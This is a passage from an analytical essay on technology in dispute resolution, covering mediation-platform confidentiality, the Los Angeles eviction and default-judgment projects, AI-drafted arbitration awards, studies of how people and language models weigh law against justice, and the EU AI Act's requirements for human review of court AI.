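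Another risk comes from what Ringort and Sela call the projection of trust. A mediator typically chooses the video service, sends the link and gives the parties an agreement that promises confidentiality. The parties may assume that the promise covers the video company, but it binds only the people in the mediation. Ringort and Sela say researchers still need to test whether people make this assumption.

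In Israel, the paper's main example, mediation law forbids mediators to use what they hear for anything except the mediation, but it does not clearly treat a platform as a mediator. Privacy law does apply to the platform, but it allows other uses if people consent, which they generally do by ticking a box under terms they have not read. The company running the platform can therefore lawfully use a conversation in ways the mediator could not.

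Ringort and Sela propose different rules for different platforms. They would give a platform built for mediation its own legal duty of confidentiality. It would need explicit consent, separate from its general terms, before using what people say about their dispute for any other purpose. A court could award compensation if the platform broke the duty. Its interface and algorithms should not undermine the parties' autonomy, and it should tell them what data an analysis used, how much weight each item had and how the system was validated. Accreditation would help mediators and courts choose a platform. Alternatively, the law could stop platforms from disclaiming liability when their software compromises the neutrality of the process or the parties' informed decisions.

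They would not impose these duties on general services such as Zoom, which most people use for other things. Mediators using these services would instead have to understand the technology, explain its risks at the start, disclose any analytical tools and let the parties refuse them. This is practical, but mediators have little power over the companies involved and can hardly renegotiate a video service's terms.

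### Who would enforce the rules, and would disclosure be enough?

An independent court could at least review a mediation platform, but when a court runs the software itself, there may be no outside check. *e-Nudging Justice* says that public institutions should be transparent about their choice architecture and open to scrutiny, but it leaves detailed ethical guidelines to later work and does not say who would enforce them. Appeals are unlikely to provide the missing oversight, because litigants will not appeal over design details such as the order of three buttons.

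Telling litigants more is a weak remedy by itself. RSI advises courts to explain how private an online process is and whether what people write in it could be used in later proceedings. This is clearly worth doing, but a notice adds text for people who already struggle to read the page, and a warning about a default may not stop them from following it. Disclosure to experts could achieve more. If courts published each version of their pages with its test results, researchers and lawyers' groups could look for bias that no individual litigant would notice.

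Privacy policies present a similar problem, since most users do not read them and there are too many for regulators to read. Bar-Ilan University's page *Dr. Ayelet Sela* describes her interest in regulating digital legal instruments through "automated governance tools". As an early step, Sela and her colleagues analysed 4,982 policies from apps in Google's Play Store (Sarne, Schler and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised topic extraction from privacy policies*). They used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. The topics largely matched those from earlier projects, which had relied on experts to label examples by hand, and included some new ones. The automated method also takes far less labour to analyse a new collection or track changes over time.

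Among later projects, *Privacy at Scale* (2020) applied topic modelling to just over a million website policies. Chowdhury, Morsalin and colleagues combine topic modelling with graphs of how the concepts in a policy relate to one another, in a system meant for auditing.

Such tools would mainly help a regulator decide where to look. A topic model can pick out the policies that discuss sharing data with other companies, but it would treat "we share your data" and "we never share your data" as the same topic. Newer language models can tell the two sentences apart and could flag contradictions. Ringort and Sela found one by hand in a mediation platform's policy, which said that the platform did not share personal information with third parties and then listed occasions when it did. No analysis of the wording can show whether a company keeps its promises. A regulator would have to inspect the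 data leaving the platform's servers to learn whether it was passing mediation transcripts to an advertiser.

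## AI in courthouses and the place of the human judge

Since January 2024, researchers at Stanford Law School have worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, on cases that usually set a company with a lawyer against a person without one. Sela is part of the team and wrote its report on evictions, *A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice* (2025), with Engstrom, Knowlton, Margaret Hagan, Daniel Bernal and Aviv Caspi. That year she also wrote *Courthouse AI and Access to Justice in the United States* with Engstrom and Knowlton. Stanford lists what appears to be the same chapter under an earlier title, Engstrom and Sela's *AI and Access to Justice*. Its subtitle refers to reasons why AI "may (or may not)" change America's high-volume courts, and the eviction report gives reasons for both possibilities.

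### Tenants who never answer

The team analysed records of 150,000 eviction filings, interviewed court users and staff, and followed people trying to use the court's services. By 2023 nearly 92 percent of landlords had a lawyer, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, according to LawNext's *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025). Bernal said in the Stanford Law School podcast *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* (2025) that about 57 percent of tenants did not answer the landlord's claim. A tenant who doesn't answer risks a default judgment, a ruling for the landlord because nobody appeared to oppose the claim. The court issued default judgments in 32 percent of its 2023 eviction cases.

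Some of these tenants had a case. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a man who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed a deadline buried in the fine print. Bernal also cited a study that found 17 percent of eviction notices in the city of Los Angeles demanded less unpaid rent than the city requires for an eviction.

The court already had an online dispute resolution platform, launched in 2021. Both sides used it in about 1 percent of eviction cases, and over two years it produced five settlements. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes online courts will widen access. No experiment on perceived fairness could have predicted it, because everyone in an experiment is already taking part. Part of the trouble was that people could not find the court's help. Its websites made up less than 0.3 percent of Google results for legal help queries,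 and its three self-help sites competed with one another.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore ask the court to take several modest steps before it does anything ambitious with AI. They want it to survey litigants by text message, extract data from the documents people file to learn which defences they raise and how cases end, and rewrite the notice it sends to every tenant. The court would then introduce a referral service that matches people with legal help, a better dispute platform with human mediators available, an assistant for checking default judgments, and eventually a single site where people can describe a problem in plain language and learn what to do next.

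A randomised trial is now testing the rewritten notice. In 2019, Sela asked online courts to run trials of this kind. The Rhode Center's *LA Superior Court* says the new version uses plainer language, links to the case file and a tool for filling in forms, and comes with text message reminders.

According to the Daily Journal's *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices* (2025), landlords' lawyers called the report unfair and unrealistic and said it ignored owners' costs and procedural burdens. They are partly right, because some tenants who don't file an answer owe the rent and know it, so a missing answer doesn't prove that a valid defence went unheard. This is a reason to measure outcomes as well as answer rates in the trial.

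### Checking judgments against people who are absent

Of the proposals, the default judgment assistant bears most directly on a judge's work. It is also for debt cases, where Bernal said 95 percent of defendants in Los Angeles file no answer. Many of the plaintiffs are companies that bought the debt from the original lender. To get a default judgment under California law, such a company must allege certain facts in its complaint, such as when the debt arose and how much the person owes, and support them with business records and a sworn declaration.

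A clerk or research attorney now has to find each allegation and compare it with the evidence, which may include credit card statements and spreadsheets printed sideways. The Stanford team took about half an hour per case. Bernal said that the court handles as many as 30,000 of these cases a year and that review at this pace is impractical. It would take up to 15,000 hours a year, or roughly eight people working full time, in a court with 4,600 employees. A full human check is therefore expensive but possible, and the argument for software is partly about budgets. That argument is stronger for small courts that have no staff to spare.

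To build the assistant, the team listed the items it must check and had law students audit real files by hand. The students recorded whether each file complied and where in the documents the proof was. These records let the team test whether the assistant found the right evidence or merely reached the right answer.

Unlike most of the software in Sela's earlier work, the assistant can do almost nothing for perceived procedural justice, because the debtor it protects is absent and can't be surveyed about the process. It could still do a good deal for actual procedural justice. The Rhode Center says the tool should "augment, not replace" human review. A clerk can check a sound application that the assistant has wrongly flagged and clear it, but has little reason to look again for a defect the assistant has missed. The debtor may then first hear of the judgment when money is taken from her wages.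 A trial of the assistant should therefore count the defects it misses, including those in files that a clerk has approved.

Engstrom has made further statements about courthouse AI that are his own, not Sela's. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports a seminar in which he argued for tools that courts provide themselves, and for starting with ones that don't depend on complex legal reasoning, because of the risk of invented facts and bias. He said courts could make their own tools, but most lack the technical staff. They could also open themselves to private suppliers, but rules about who may give legal advice stand in the way, and some 14,000 local jurisdictions have no standard technology to build for. The same account says the default judgment system could catch up to 10 percent of problematic judgments, which, taken literally, means it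 would miss at least 90 percent.

In *We should focus on—and invest in—AI that serves people without lawyers*, Engstrom also argues that a court is not neutral if it restricts litigants' access to AI help. Sela argued in 2019 that help can itself compromise neutrality by steering people. A referral tool has to address both concerns. Hagan described one that would replace a flyer listing 40 organisations with a top three. The shorter list is much more useful to a tenant with ten days to respond, but it also makes the ranking matter a great deal.

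### More people suing without lawyers

Federal courts have the opposite problem from Los Angeles, with more people arriving without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant rose from a long-run average of 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents. These cases generated 158 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than they did before AI. In their sample of 1,600 complaints, software that detects AI-written text flagged almost none from before the chatbots and more than 18 percent of those from 2026.

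Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted self-represented plaintiffs in about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. The increase is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is still uncertain.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while household debt was growing. In Shah and Levy's own data, the self-represented share rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, when no chatbot could have been responsible. The biggest annual jump came in 2025, as federal agencies were dropping enforcement work and leaving people to sue for themselves. The formulaic cases are also the ones that people with little money tend to have. The response also questions the detection software, because such programs have wrongly flagged the writing of non-native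 English speakers.

The last objection doesn't affect the count of cases, which comes from court records. The others seriously weaken any claim that AI explains the whole rise, but they don't rule out a large contribution, especially to the steeper growth of 2024 and 2025. Financial hardship and easier drafting could easily reinforce each other, since debt can give someone a reason to go to court and a chatbot can write the complaint.

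Georgetown's critic also objects to describing these litigants as a burden. By the critic's reading of the data, they now lose 6 percent less often than before ChatGPT and settle 3 percent more often. Some of the new cases may therefore be good ones that nobody would previously have brought, but someone still has to read them. *Pro Se Automation*, another version of Shah and Levy's paper, compares the courts with a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. Unlike a magazine, which can hire more editors, federal courts cannot easily add judges or turn cases away. Corporate debt collectors can also use AI to file in bulk. Under this pressure, a court that has bought software to help its judges will be tempted to let the software decide more.

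### When software drafts and a person signs

Sela has taken no position on whether a court may ever let software decide a case alone. She has previously warned about machine-made justice and personalised outcomes, but without ruling out such decisions. The Los Angeles tools she helped to propose leave judgment to people. On Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Applications* page, her lab lists human oversight and the limits of automation as questions to study.

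Orna Rabinovich-Einy, who has written with Sela about Israel's online tribunals, starts from the bolder forecast that algorithms will take over much of the work of judges and mediators. In her EU-funded project on the "vanishing third party", she asks what would make the result just. According to CORDIS's *Smart computers as judges*, the project will study data from real systems in France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, run laboratory experiments, and draft model rules of procedure for courts that automate. Those rules would have to cover the decision itself as well as the design and testing of the screens that lead to it, which Sela's 2019 proposals address.

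Sela doesn't treat full automation as settled. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy ask whether society should hand these roles over to AI completely, even if it performs them as well as people do. They are concerned about what it means to go through a dispute without ever dealing with a human third party. Better software cannot resolve this concern, because the concern isn't about how well the software performs.

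An arrangement between the two is already in use. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, opened what it calls an AI arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says that it trained the system on its own past awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The service now takes commercial cases too. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes the division of labour:

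| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities | The parties confirm or correct the summaries |
| Overview | Sets out the positions, key issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator receives their comments |
| Analysis | Analyses the key issues | The arbitrator gives feedback, but the parties never see the analysis |
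| Award | Drafts a proposed award | The arbitrator revises and issues it, and the parties see only the final version |

The first stage addresses a serious weakness in many court systems. If the summary called the water heater's leak a late excuse, the customer could read that and correct it. But she can check only the software's summary of what she said. She never sees the analysis, so if it gives her photographs no weight because they are undated, she cannot object and must rely on the arbitrator to notice.

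The arbitrator may well notice errors in the draft. Arbitrators are trained specialists with few cases, and the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes them responsible for catching errors. But by the time the arbitrator decides, the software has already chosen the issues, analysed them and written a fluent draft with citations to the record. Starting again from the documents takes effort, and the software is largely meant to save that effort. The AAA reports savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. If some of this comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each file, those shorter reviews also raise the risk that they miss errors.

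One useful measure would be how often arbitrators change the result in the draft. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators aren't reading them carefully. The AAA could distinguish between the two by giving arbitrators practice files with errors planted in the draft and counting how many they find. A court could test its clerks the same way.

Both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, or they get an ordinary arbitration. A tenant facing eviction has no such choice, so businesses' satisfaction with the service would be little help in deciding whether a housing court should copy it.

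### How much human involvement looks fair

Public opinion may do little to keep the human role in such a system substantial. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States, recruited online, to rate government procedures from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Each person read about three decisions, none involving a court: where to send police, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. The degree of human involvement varied between groups.

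- **Human and algorithm together**, with the official always carrying out a separate analysis: 5.20.
- **Human alone**: 4.89.
- **Mostly algorithm**, with an official who had the final say but only sometimes carried out an analysis: 4.84.
- **Algorithm alone**, with no possibility of a human overruling it: 4.64.

The differences are small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. The arrangement that defenders of human oversight usually have in mind scored highest. But the third group's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of a human working alone, even though that group was told the official would usually rely on the algorithm. A court that cares only about ratings could keep a judge who seldom reads the case file, and its ratings would fall very little.

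Beliefs about accuracy partly explained why people liked the combination best. But people still disliked the algorithm working alone after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach took those beliefs into account. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that doubts about accuracy explain much of the human-AI fairness gap. The two studies used different decisions and descriptions, so each could be right about its own setting. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's result applies to courts, proof that an AI judge is accurate would not be enough to make people accept it.

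### Models that follow the law too well

A reviewing judge also needs to know what kinds of mistakes to look for, and invented cases are only the most obvious. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. In the cases they used, a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their makers have since released newer ones.

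People balanced law and justice, but the models largely left justice out of both their decisions and their reasons when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Prompting them to consider how sympathetic the litigant was, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

Suppose a rule says that a customer must let the first plumber try to fix her heater before she pays anyone else, but she called another plumber at midnight because water was coming through the ceiling. A human judge might bend the rule a little and reduce the bill. Based on Katz and Zamir's results, a model instructed to apply the law would probably order her to pay in full, while one instructed to be fair might ignore the rule entirely. Whoever writes the instructions would therefore decide for every customer a question that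 judges normally decide case by case. Newer models may do better, but a court would need to test its chosen model with the exact instructions it planned to use.

The models also varied much less than people did from one decision to the next. This is an advantage, because two tenants with the same facts should not get different results because one judge is stricter. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. When judges disagree, a harsh reading of a rule hurts only some litigants, and lawyers can cite the disagreement on appeal. If every courtroom uses the same model, the harsh reading applies to everyone and may look like settled law.

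Consistency also does not show that anyone considered what a litigant had to say. A program that ruled for the landlord every time would be perfectly consistent. According to Solum, a decision's authority depends partly on the losing side's chance to take part, which makes the finding about reasons troubling. Having to give reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models', which suggests that writing reasons constrained the models' decisions less than it would a judge's.

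### What European law asks of the human reviewer

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in arbitration and mediation. The class excludes purely administrative tools. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

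These rules require more than a human signature on the order, because they account for the possibility that a reviewer has the power to disagree but never uses it. Courts that use such systems must also assign the review to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a draft, so each court would still have to work out how many drafts a judge can properly check in a day.
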